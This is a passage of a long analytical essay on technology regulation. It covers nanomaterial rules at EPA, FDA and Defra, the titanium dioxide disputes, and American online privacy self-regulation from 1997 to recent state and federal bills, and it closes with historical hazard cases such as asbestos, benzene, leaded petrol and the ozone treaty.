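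Davies also doubted that the Act would work well for nanomaterials that did count as new. EPA's rules exempted chemicals made in quantities of 10,000 kilograms a year or less from the normal notice requirements, and almost all nanomaterials at the time would have qualified. If the agency lacked the information to judge a new chemical, it could usually restrict the chemical only by finding that it might present an unreasonable risk. Davies called this a "Catch 22" because the agency needed the missing information to make that finding. Existing chemicals were even harder to restrict. EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, and a court overturned most of it in 1991.

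Andrew Maynard, a physicist who advised the Washington research group Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, said EPA's approach ignored researchers' findings that nanostructures with the same molecular identity could present different hazards, according to analytica-world's *Are nanoscale materials new or existing chemical substances*. He later pointed out that a nanomaterial's safety might depend on the number of particles or their total surface area, which rules triggered by weight or volume can miss.

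EPA had a practical argument against classifying chemicals as new by size alone. Such a test would have covered familiar materials like carbon black, a sooty powder with nanoscale grains that tyre makers had used for decades, and given reviewers more work than they could handle. Davies preferred to use the Act's significant new use rule instead, which allows EPA to review a new use of an existing chemical as if the chemical were new. He expected industry to challenge such a rule in court.

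The FDA was more open about the limits of its powers. In July 2007 its nanotechnology task force reported that the agency had broad authority over drugs, medical devices and food additives, because companies had to submit safety data before selling them. It had much less authority over cosmetics and dietary supplements, which companies could sell without approval. The task force mostly proposed issuing guidance to companies and requesting data, and did not ask for new statutes.

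Davies considered this gap serious because people put cosmetics directly on their skin. He noted that in 2006 manufacturers did not have to register with the FDA, tell it their ingredients or report injuries, and the agency could not order a recall. Congress closed much of the gap in 2022, when it gave the FDA power to recall dangerous cosmetics and required companies to report serious injuries.

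### What companies volunteered

Regulators in both countries first tried asking companies to provide information voluntarily. The British scheme came from the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), which had taken over most of MAFF's work after the BSE crisis.

Defra (2006) admitted in its response to a public consultation that there was "very little evidence" about the risks, and that this made it hard to tell how far existing controls covered nanomaterials. It asked manufacturers, importers, users and researchers for whatever data they had on free nanomaterials, including their size, uses and toxicity. It promised to keep commercially sensitive data confidential and did not ask for new animal tests.

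Several groups wanted Defra to make reporting compulsory. Defra replied that it lacked enough evidence to justify that, although the scheme was meant to collect that evidence. It promised to act quickly if the need for controls became clear. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering supported the scheme provided it did not delay the research they had called for in 2004.

Defra's Voluntary Reporting Scheme opened in September 2006 and was due to run for two years. By May 2008 it had received nine submissions, seven from industry and two from academia, with none in the latest quarter, as Bergeson (2008) reported in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*. By the end of the year it had received 11. Reviews commissioned by the government had found existing law "broadly sufficient", in GAO's summary, but warned that nanomaterials could escape rules that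 applied only above a certain weight or volume. In 2009 the government accepted that it might have to adjust those rules.

EPA launched its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008, when the British response was already poor. In the basic part, the agency asked companies for existing information on their materials' properties, hazards, uses and safety precautions. In the in-depth part, it invited them to pay for new tests. EPA staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations directly, and presented the programme at more than 30 meetings.

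EPA had estimated in its planning documents that 615 organisations might respond. Thirty-one companies and associations, about 5 per cent of that number, sent information on 132 materials. By December 2008 only four companies had agreed to join the in-depth programme, and very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happened to the material in the environment.

Officials compared the submissions with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' list of consumer products. They estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The estimate is rough, because both sources included unverified manufacturers' claims and the catalogue mixed research samples with commercial products. But a moderate error would not have changed the conclusion that most of the nanomaterials had gone unreported.

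EPA nevertheless wrote that the programme "can be considered successful". It had some reason to, since officials had learned what companies were making and found several that should have filed notices for their nanotubes and fullerenes. But EPA acknowledged in the same report that important safety data were still missing and that most companies seemed unwilling to test their materials voluntarily.

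Companies had little to gain by taking part in Defra's voluntary reporting scheme. Many respondents to Defra's consultation had warned that firms would withhold anything a competitor could use, and small start-ups often had no safety data to send. A company with a worrying test result had even less reason to volunteer it. When France made annual reporting compulsory in 2013 for anyone handling 100 grams or more of a nanomaterial, it received more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. This was far more than the British scheme received, though the figures are not strictly comparable because French distributors had to report as well as manufacturers.

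### Compulsory rules, ten years later

In 2009 EPA announced that it would reconsider its position on size, and it planned to propose two rules by December 2010. One would have treated nanoscale versions of listed chemicals as significant new uses, requiring companies to notify the agency before making them, but it never took effect. The other, which required companies to report what they already knew, became final in January 2017 and took effect that August.

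Under the 2017 rule, companies that make or process certain listed chemicals at the nanoscale must tell EPA once about the amounts they produce, how people might be exposed and any safety studies they have. Companies planning a new nanoscale form generally have to report 135 days in advance. They do not need EPA's approval or any new tests. According to EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials*, the agency also changed the exemption for small firms, which in the final rule covered companies with annual sales below $11 million. GAO had warned in 2010 that such an exemption could leave out many start-ups developing nanomaterials.

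Congress addressed Davies's "Catch 22" separately. Since 2016, EPA has had to make a finding on each new chemical before manufacture begins, and to restrict the chemical if the information is insufficient. But the old definition remained, so a nanoscale form of a listed chemical still does not count as new. In September 2025, EPA's Inventory page still referred readers to the 2008 approach.

In 2011 the European Commission recommended calling a material a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measured 1 to 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. Counting particles matters because a few large grains can make up most of a powder's weight even when most of its particles are nanoparticles. The Commission revised the wording in 2022 but kept the 50 per cent threshold. Since 2013, cosmetics labels in the EU have had to mark nanomaterial ingredients with "(nano)".

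The Commission said in 2008 that REACH, the EU's chemical registration law, already covered nanomaterials, although the law had no specific provisions for them. Since January 2020, companies registering a chemical under REACH have had to describe each nanoscale form and show that it is safe to use. This requirement is close to what the British academies recommended in 2004, though REACH generally applies only to companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year.

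### The disputes over titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide had whitened sweets and sauces for decades under the label E171, and a substantial share of its particles were nanoscale. In 2017 French researchers reported that four of 11 rats given E171 in their drinking water for 100 days developed early abnormal growths in the colon. France suspended the use of E171 in food from 2020. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned it from food in 2022, with a six-month transition that ended that August.

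The authority had lost confidence in an earlier assurance, though it had not found that anyone had been harmed. The Commission decided that a whitener with no nutritional value did not justify the uncertainty. Regulators in Canada and experts advising the World Health Organization looked at much of the same evidence and found no good reason to stop using the additive.

Another European decision, made in 2019, relied heavily on Heinrich's rat study to classify some titanium dioxide powders as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. Manufacturers sued, and in November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification. The regulators' scientific committee had used the density of solid grains to calculate how full the rats' lungs became, but the grains clump into less dense lumps that take up more room. It had therefore underestimated how badly the dust clogged the lungs, and tumours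 in badly clogged rat lungs are weaker evidence of a cancer risk to people. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected appeals by France and the Commission. The rulings concern inhaled powder and leave the food ban in force.

### The evidence of harm

The most worrying experiments involved carbon nanotubes. In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues in Edinburgh injected nanotubes or asbestos into the abdomens of mice and examined the lining of the body cavity up to a week later. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scar-like lumps similar to those caused by long asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not. The injections bypassed the lungs, and the experiment was too short to show whether cancer would follow.

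A two-year Japanese study published in 2016 came closer to real exposure by having rats breathe a stiff type of nanotube known as MWNT-7. These rats developed more lung cancers than rats that breathed clean air, but none developed mesothelioma, the cancer most closely associated with asbestos. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed MWNT-7 as possibly carcinogenic to humans in 2014, but judged the evidence insufficient to classify other nanotubes.

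There is less evidence from humans. NIOSH researchers examined 108 workers at 12 American sites that made or used carbon nanotubes and nanofibres. Workers with higher exposure tended to have higher levels of some markers of inflammation in their blood and sputum. Because the researchers examined each worker only once, they could not tell whether these markers would lead to disease.

In 2009 Chinese doctors described seven women with severe lung damage who had worked for several months with a plastic coating that contained nanoparticles. Two of the women died. The doctors found nanoparticles in the women's lungs and suspected that the particles had caused the damage, but the workroom had almost no ventilation and the women had also breathed fumes from heated plastic. Critics argued that the fumes alone could explain the illness.

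Nobody has shown that engineered nanomaterials have caused mass illness of the kind people feared in the 2000s. This is fairly good evidence that sunscreens containing them don't cause such illness, because millions of people have used these sunscreens for decades. Several studies have also found that nanoparticles hardly penetrate undamaged skin. The evidence is weaker for inhaled nanotubes, because few people work with them and asbestos diseases often appear 20 to 40 years after exposure, which is longer than many nanotube workers have been exposed.

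## What followed when the internet was left to regulate itself?

EPA and Defra asked companies to volunteer information about nanomaterials but kept the job of writing any rules. In 1997 the Clinton administration had gone further and left online privacy to self-regulation, which officials expected to protect people well enough. Over the next three years, researchers tested that expectation by surveying hundreds of websites.

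### The Framework of 1997

On 1 July 1997 the White House published its policy on internet trade, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Officials wrote that the internet made it easy to collect personal information, reuse it and send it on instantly, and that this could reduce people's privacy if nobody managed it carefully. But they wanted industry to manage it.

Officials left the internet to regulate itself partly because private companies had driven its expansion, although the government had helped pay for its early development. They also thought regulations were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". The network crossed borders, and officials feared that other governments would impose taxes, licences and content rules that would choke online trade. They described stopping such measures early as a strong motive for the policy.

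Debra Valentine, then general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, gave further reasons for self-regulation in a speech around the start of 2000. She argued that companies know their own practices best, that they can revise a voluntary code faster than Congress can amend a law, and that voluntary codes avoid most of the free-speech disputes that government rules provoke. She described a tentative view that self-regulation and existing law might together be enough, but thought agreement on it might be breaking down. She also warned that companies might not enforce their codes, or might use them to limit competition.

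The White House supported some new laws. In the same document, it promised a bill to carry out two copyright treaties, and Congress passed one the next year. It also accepted that governments should act against online fraud. Copyright owners therefore got new binding rules, while people worried about their personal data mostly had to rely on promises. The difference had some justification, because the United States had a long tradition of copyright law but no general privacy law to extend.

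Officials wrote that if industry could not protect privacy effectively, "we will reevaluate this policy", but they set no deadline and did not define "effectively". President Clinton told federal departments to encourage self-regulation wherever appropriate, in a directive printed in the *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997).

Congress had already dealt with the separate question of who is legally responsible for what users post. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat a website as the publisher of material that somebody else posted. If a customer posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant, the owner can sue the customer but not the site. The site can also remove posts in good faith without becoming liable for the ones it leaves up. Congress was responding to a 1995 New York ruling that the online service Prodigy was legally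 a publisher, partly because it moderated its message boards. That ruling gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 does not protect a company from federal criminal law, copyright claims or liability for its own words.

### What the surveys found

The FTC judged websites against four "fair information practices", which go back to an American government report of 1973. An online bookshop that followed them would do the following:

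- Notice: it tells customers what information it collects and how it will use it, before collecting any.
- Choice: it lets them refuse uses that go beyond the order, such as advertising emails or the sale of their addresses.
- Access: it lets them see what it has recorded about them and correct or delete mistakes.
- Security: it takes reasonable steps to protect the information from theft and misuse.

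In March 1998, 40 FTC staff spent two weeks searching more than 1,400 sites. The FTC reported that 92 per cent of the 674 American commercial sites in its main sample collected personal information, but only 14 per cent disclosed anything about what they did with it. About 2 per cent had a comprehensive privacy policy.

The FTC concluded that industry had fallen short, yet it gave companies more time. In its July testimony, the FTC (1998) pointed to several promising efforts as well as considerable barriers. More than 80 companies and trade associations had formed the Online Privacy Alliance and published guidelines, but the Alliance did not check whether its members followed them. Other groups ran seal programmes, which let a website display a privacy seal if it paid a fee and agreed to follow a code and accept some monitoring.

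| Survey | Sites sampled | Collected personal data | Disclosed anything | Addressed all four practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1998 | 674 US commercial sites | 92% | 14% | Not reported |
| Georgetown University, 1999 | 361, from the 7,500 busiest servers | 93% | 66% | 10% |
| FTC, 2000 | 335, each with at least 39,000 visitors a month | 97% | 88% | 20% of the 324 that collected identifying data |

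Part of the rise in disclosure from 14 to 66 per cent came from a change in sampling. The FTC drew its 1998 sample from a business directory, while Mary Culnan, the Georgetown professor who ran the 1999 survey with industry funding, drew hers from a list of busy sites. In 1998, 71 per cent of the most popular sites already disclosed something.

Still, many more companies were telling visitors something about privacy. In *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online*, written for the FTC, Landesberg and Mazzarella (1999) described "real progress" and concluded that a law was "not appropriate at this time". Three of the four commissioners voted to send the report to Congress. Sheila Anthony, who already preferred a law, agreed with only part of it.

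For the next survey, in early 2000, FTC staff read the sites' privacy policies as well as counting them. *Privacy Online* (2000) reported that only 20 per cent of the sites in the random sample that collected identifying data at least partly followed all four practices, compared with 42 per cent of the 91 sites surveyed from the 100 busiest. Only 27 sites, or 8 per cent of the random sample, displayed a privacy seal. About half of those addressed all four practices, so roughly one site in 25 had both a seal and a policy that addressed all four.

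The scoring was generous on access and security. A site earned credit for access if it let customers update an email address, whatever else it had recorded about them, and credit for security if it included a single sentence on the subject. Staff also found policies that contradicted themselves. One company wrote that it "does not sell or rent user information to anyone", then listed the business partners and sponsors that might receive it.

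The survey also recorded third-party cookies, small files that let an outside company, usually an advertising network, recognise the same computer on many sites. Outside companies tried to place them on 57 per cent of the sites in the random sample, and only 22 per cent of those sites mentioned it, so more than four sites in ten were letting outsiders track visitors without telling them. This tracking was the beginning of the advertising business that later paid for much of the internet, and the four practices had little effect on it if nobody told visitors about it.

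### Why children got a law and adults did not

The 1998 survey also covered 212 children's websites. Eighty-nine per cent collected personal information from children, 54 per cent disclosed something about their practices, and fewer than 10 per cent gave parents any control. The FTC asked Congress for a children's privacy law straight away but put off a recommendation on adults' privacy.

Fifty-four per cent of children's sites made disclosures, against 14 per cent of ordinary commercial sites, so the industry's record on disclosure cannot explain why the FTC asked for a law for children first. In September 1998 the FTC told Congress that self-regulation had not protected children adequately, but in June it had reached much the same conclusion about everyone. The FTC more likely put children first because few people believed an eight-year-old could read a privacy policy and decide whether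 to accept it. The White House had singled out children for this reason in 1997 and warned that government might have to act. Few companies wanted to defend collecting a child's address without asking a parent, which probably helped.

Clinton signed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October 1998, four months after the FTC's report. Sites that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, must tell parents what they collect and get their consent first. Parents can see the information and stop its further use. Sites may not demand more information than a game or competition needs.

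The law also gave the FTC stronger enforcement powers over children's data than it had over adults' data. In 1998, GeoCities, a popular host of personal web pages, settled FTC accusations that it had misled members about who would receive their information, and it paid no fine. Under the children's law, the FTC can seek fines for a first offence, and in 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million over data that YouTube had collected from children.

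But the law has a large gap, because Congress protected only children under 13. The FTC had proposed that sites collecting information from older children should tell their parents and let them have it removed. Many general sites responded to the law by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking for a date of birth, and children soon learned to lie about it.

### A request for a law, and its withdrawal

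In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress to require all four practices of commercial websites that collect identifying information from consumers. The agency could already punish companies that broke their privacy promises, but it could not require them to make any. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by publishing a vague policy, or none.

Orson Swindle, one of the two commissioners in the minority, called the report "embarrassingly flawed". In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, he objected mainly that his colleagues had not weighed the costs of a law against its benefits. He cited the children's law, whose detailed rules had taken effect that April, as a warning. Press reports described small companies closing their services for children, and one lawyer put the cost of compliance for her clients at $60,000 to $100,000 a year.

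Swindle also disputed the numbers. The 1999 and 2000 surveys had scored sites differently, and on the most comparable method the share addressing all four practices had risen from 10 per cent to 25. The survey also recorded only what sites wrote, so a company that protected its data well without saying so got no credit. These are fair points, but even on the corrected figure, three-quarters of the sites did not address all four practices.

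Swindle was more persuasive about lost sales. The majority had cited a forecast that privacy fears could cost online shops up to $18 billion by 2002, out of a projected total of $40 billion. His office obtained the full study and found that the forecast assumed industry would do nothing and the government would pass a law, which would convince consumers that their fears were justified. The forecast was therefore weak support for passing a law. Americans spent about $45 billion online in 2002, without a general privacy law.

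Thomas Leary, who agreed with part of the report, wanted a law that required only notice and applied to ordinary shops too. In a statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he argued that customers could choose the privacy they wanted if companies described their practices clearly. He also saw that privacy was a special case, because someone who buys a bad toaster loses its price, but personal information that has spread "cannot be retrieved".

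Leary's proposal depended on people reading the notices. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that an American would need more than 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every site he or she visited.

Congress had not acted by 2001, when President George W. Bush appointed a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) said it was "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write a workable law. Banks had just sent millions of customers privacy notices under a 1999 financial law, and hardly anyone could understand them. He also doubted that rules should apply only online, and wanted better evidence of costs now that the internet's growth was slowing. He argued that the country needed "more law enforcement, not more laws", and promised to spend 50 per cent more on protecting privacy.

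Muris tried to show progress by comparing all sites in 1998, when 2 per cent had privacy notices, with the most popular sites in 2000, when almost all did. This set the worst-performing group in one year against the best-performing group in another. Among the most popular sites, 44 per cent already had a comprehensive policy in 1998.

*Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commission's Privacy Agenda* (Anthony, 2001) supported the extra enforcement but argued that Muris had not justified dropping the request for a law. Anthony thought the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself, and the 2000 survey supported her. Muris did not dispute that survey or offer a newer one, so the FTC had changed its policy without new evidence that the problem had shrunk. The policy probably changed more because the FTC had a new chairman than because of the evidence.

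Enforcement had some success. The national "do not call" list that Muris proposed opened in 2003 and became one of the FTC's most popular programmes. The Facebook case showed the limits of existing law. In 2011 the company settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and paid no fine. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The FTC could then fine Facebook $5 billion because the company had broken the earlier settlement.

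### The case for light rules

Defenders of the 1997 policy can point to growth. The White House predicted that internet commerce might total tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century, and estimates for American online retail sales in 1999 ranged from $20 billion to $33 billion. Online advertising revenue rose from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999. Most of the companies that came to dominate the internet outside China were American.

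These figures do not show how much the light rules contributed. The United States also had cheap local telephone calls, plentiful venture capital and a large market with one main language. Europe adopted a data protection law in 1995, and Europeans also took to online shopping, although Europe produced few companies of the same size.

The evidence is stronger for Section 230. Without its protection from liability for users' posts, a site that hosts millions of reviews or videos could not check them all in advance, and it would have good reason to delete anything that drew a complaint. In 2018 Congress removed some of that protection for sites that knowingly help sex traffickers. Within days, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its personal advertisements section, although most people using it were looking for a date.

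But Congress could have kept Section 230's protection from lawsuits over users' posts and still adopted the FTC's four privacy practices, because those practices cover what a company does with its customers' data.

### Europe and the American states

The European law of 1995 barred companies from sending personal data to countries without adequate protection. The United States had no general privacy law, so in 2000 the two sides agreed that American companies could receive European data if they publicly promised to follow certain principles. The FTC would punish those that broke the promise. The EU's highest court struck down this arrangement in 2015, mainly because American intelligence agencies could access the data. It struck down the replacement in 2020, and a third version has been in force since 2023.

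In 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation replaced the 1995 law. Companies need a legal reason to use personal data, and people can see their records and often have them deleted. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

Swindle's worry about costs has some support from Europe. The economist Rebecca Janssen and her colleagues found that the regulation drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new launches. Some of these apps may have depended on data that their users would never have agreed to share, so losing them may not have been entirely bad. Still, the rules were a heavier burden for small developers than for Google.

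California passed the first broad state privacy law in 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures to put a strict privacy measure to a public vote, and the legislature passed its own version within about a week so that he would withdraw his. Other states followed. Supporters of a federal privacy bill said that 22 states had privacy laws by June 2026, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

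That bill, the SECURE Data Act, would create one national standard. Republicans presented it as an American alternative to Europe's rules, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Business groups that had once opposed a federal law now wanted one because companies were struggling with different rules in each state. Universities had wanted federal rules on genetic engineering in 1977 for a similar reason. Critics objected that the bill would override stronger state laws, and Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* described their complaint that it favoured companies over consumers.

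Later that month key House members announced a bipartisan agreement to include privacy provisions in a children's internet safety bill, along with rules for data brokers, which buy and sell personal information. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) described the bill as a step closer to becoming law. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counted 49 federal privacy bills by September. The firm sells help with privacy rules, so it has a reason to make the field look busy, but the count suggests Congress was far from settling on one bill.

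### Platform laws and lawsuits over young users

Europe and Britain also stopped relying on platforms to police themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess every year the serious risks they create, including risks to children, and to pay independent auditors to check their work. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, charging the social network X €120 million, partly because its blue "verified" ticks misled users.

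Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue if they fail to protect users from illegal content or children from harmful content. Since July 2025, sites that allow pornography have had to check users' ages by methods stronger than asking for a date of birth. Downloads of software that disguises a user's location jumped the week this rule took effect, so some people were getting round the checks. It is too early to tell how much safer children are.

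In the United States, much of the pressure on platforms has come through the courts. Thousands of plaintiffs, including families, school districts and states, have sued social media companies over harm to young people. Because Section 230 blocks most claims about what users post, they have mostly challenged the companies' design choices, such as endless feeds, videos that play automatically and notifications that arrive at night. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed some of these claims to proceed and dismissed others.

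In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of children on its platforms. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine.

A verdict about one woman does not show how social media affects teenagers in general. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research had not established that social media harms adolescents' health across the population, though it may well harm some of them. Meta and Google said they would appeal the verdict, which could lead higher courts to decide whether Section 230 protects a feed's design as well as its posts.

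## How does an early claim of control change what is done later?

In 1997, when the White House left online privacy to industry, few companies depended on tracking people across websites, and a rule against it would have cost companies little. By the time strict privacy laws took effect in Europe and California two decades later, many companies relied on such tracking. The claim that self-regulation would be enough had prevailed during the years when companies could have changed most easily.

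David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He advised choosing technologies that are cheap to correct and continuing to look for mistakes.

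A claim of control can make both halves of this dilemma worse. People who believe it have less reason to study the technology, so knowledge arrives later while investment continues at the same pace. Leaded petrol is an example. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many American experts warned in 1925 that adding lead to petrol would probably harm health. The fuel went on sale anyway, and manufacturers designed engines around it. The United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet new exhaust limits.

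The European Environment Agency has published two collections of case histories of hazards. For the first, *Late lessons from early warnings*, Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001) asked specialists on 14 hazards when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, and what acting or failing to act had cost. The agency's director wrote in the preface that "misplaced 'certainty' about the absence of harm" had helped to delay action in most of the cases.

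### Evidence that nobody collects

In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a British government inquiry about a patient with lung disease who had worked in an asbestos factory. The man said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray added that factories now took considerable trouble to control the dust, so the disease was less likely than before. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, nobody checked the story of the nine deaths or examined the factory's other workers, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

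The first proper health survey of British asbestos workers came out in 1930. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, affected 66 per cent of those with at least 20 years in the job and none of those with less than four. An inspector who had looked only at recent recruits would have concluded that the factories were safe.

Murray's argument also remained usable for decades. Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, and by then an employer has usually reduced the dust and can blame the illness on the old conditions. Nobody can prove that the new conditions also cause disease until at least another 20 years have passed. In 1965 researchers studying a factory in Rochdale suggested that its special dangers to life might have been "completely eliminated". British factory inspectors, who also counted people who worked with asbestos products outside the factories, saw no such fall in disease.

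The same thing happened with BSE on a shorter timescale. Ministers kept citing the absence of evidence, but the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* lists the studies their ministry had not begun. Research on whether cows passed the disease to their calves started in 1989, three years after vets had identified it, and eventually showed that they did. The favoured explanation was that BSE came from scrapie, but experiments on whether scrapie could infect cattle did not start until 1996.

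Funders also neglect hazards for other reasons, mainly because they find products more attractive. The European Environment Agency's second *Late lessons from early warnings* collection (2013) estimates that about 1 per cent of the EU's public research money for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over the previous decade went to studying their possible hazards.

### Voluntary schemes and first labels

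After the warnings of 1925, the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health doctor, set a voluntary limit on the lead in petrol. Refiners were already using about that much, so the limit restrained nobody, and the government raised it in the late 1950s. Anyone who asked for a law could be told that a limit already existed.

A voluntary scheme can also delay compulsory rules. Officials have to launch it, wait for replies and evaluate them, and it is awkward to propose compulsory rules while the scheme is still running. The EPA opened its voluntary programme on nanomaterials in 2008, and its compulsory reporting rule took effect nine years later. Voluntary action can still work when people know an alternative to the risky practice. Swedish farmers cut back on antibiotics in animal feed before any law required it, because they knew other ways to keep their animals healthy.

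Officials' first description of a hazard can last even longer than a voluntary scheme, because it settles which agency is responsible and which experts that agency consults. American refiners began adding the chemical MTBE to petrol around 1979 to replace lead, and later used far more of it to make fuel burn more cleanly. The people who assessed it were experts on engines, combustion and air pollution. But MTBE dissolves easily in water, breaks down slowly and makes water taste foul even in tiny amounts, and petrol station tanks often leaked. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, had to close wells that provided about half of its water. The European Environment Agency notes that information about the danger to water was available when MTBE was introduced.

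An agency that later notices the gap may also lack the legal power to fill it. The US Department of Agriculture could review engineered crops only as possible plant pests, and EPA could not treat a nanoscale powder as a new chemical if its molecules were already on the agency's list of existing chemicals.

### Who has to prove what

Once an institution has said a product is safe, critics usually have to prove it is not, often with evidence that the manufacturer holds. In the early 1960s Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, found asbestos diseases in 15 of 17 patients from one factory. The company refused him access to its records, so he used trade union records of insulation workers instead. Of 392 workers with at least 20 years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis. In Britain, the manufacturer Turner Brothers had asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its Rochdale workers. When he found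 that those with long exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, the directors tried to stop him from publishing.

How much proof critics must provide is a separate decision. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* describes a range of standards from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt". A low standard means companies will sometimes pay to remove a harmless product, while mistakes under a high standard harm the health of workers and consumers.

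Benzene, a solvent that can cause leukaemia, shows how much the standard matters. According to Infante's *Benzene*, doctors had known that it poisoned the bone marrow since an 1897 Swedish report on young women who made bicycle tyres. In 1978 the American workplace safety agency cut the permitted level in factory air from 10 parts per million to 1. Oil companies and others sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court overturned the new limit because the agency had not shown that 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. The Court's objection was reasonable, since the agency had not estimated how many lives the change would save. The agency did the calculations and reissued the same limit in 1987, but in the meantime American workers could legally breathe ten times as much benzene as it wanted to allow.

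### When the assurance fails

The agency's 2013 collection attributes a slow loss of public support for scientists partly to repeated cases of misplaced certainty. After such a failure, people may not believe officials who say a risk is small, even when the officials are right. In December 1997 the British government banned the sale of beef on the bone, such as T-bone steaks. Its scientific advisers had put the chance that such meat would infect even one person in the following year at about 5 per cent. The ban lasted two years. Before March 1996 a minister could have described the risk and let shoppers decide, but by 1997 the public had been told too often that the risk from beef was small. Europe's halt on approving genetically engineered crops, which began soon afterwards, was partly due to the same distrust.

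A reaction that looks excessive in hindsight may have been sensible when nobody knew how many people would fall ill. Broken assurances also don't always lead to an excessive reaction. Most Facebook users stayed after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Leaving would have meant leaving their friends behind, whereas shoppers could easily give up beef.

### How long the delays lasted

The table shows the delay until a binding rule either banned the use or cut the permitted exposure to the level still allowed today.

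| Hazard | First credible warning | First partial control | Effective control | Years from warning to effective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898, a factory inspector's report | 1931, dust rules for manufacturers | 1999, ban | 101 |
| Benzene, American workplaces | 1897, Swedish and French doctors' reports | 1971, limit of 10 parts per million | 1987, limit of 1 part per million | 90 |
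| Leaded petrol, United States | 1925, warnings from health experts | Late 1920s, voluntary limit | 1996, ban for road vehicles | 71 |

These figures depend on the choice of end date. I did not count the 1931 asbestos rules as effective, because they ignored people who installed or removed asbestos and inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. Counting them would make the asbestos lag 33 years. For leaded petrol, 1975 is also a defensible end date, because that was when American drivers began to buy large numbers of cars that needed unleaded fuel.

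### Why the ozone treaty came sooner

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans four years later. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. The signatories later tightened the treaty, and rich countries had almost stopped producing these gases by 1996.

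It took 13 years to get from the warning about CFCs to a binding treaty, and 22 to nearly end their production in rich countries. Even this response was not especially precautionary. The European Environment Agency points out that regulators mostly neglected the theory until scientists had measured the loss of ozone. It adds that a satellite had detected the loss before 1985, but scientists had set its readings aside as suspect. World production of the main CFCs fell after 1974, then recovered by the mid-1980s as manufacturers found other uses for them.

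Several things made the ozone case easier. Consumers could act at once by buying a roll-on deodorant. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) charts the effect of the 1974 call for a boycott alongside that of the treaty. Only a few large companies made CFCs, and they expected to sell the replacements. American producers, already regulated at home, wanted their foreign competitors regulated too. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply.

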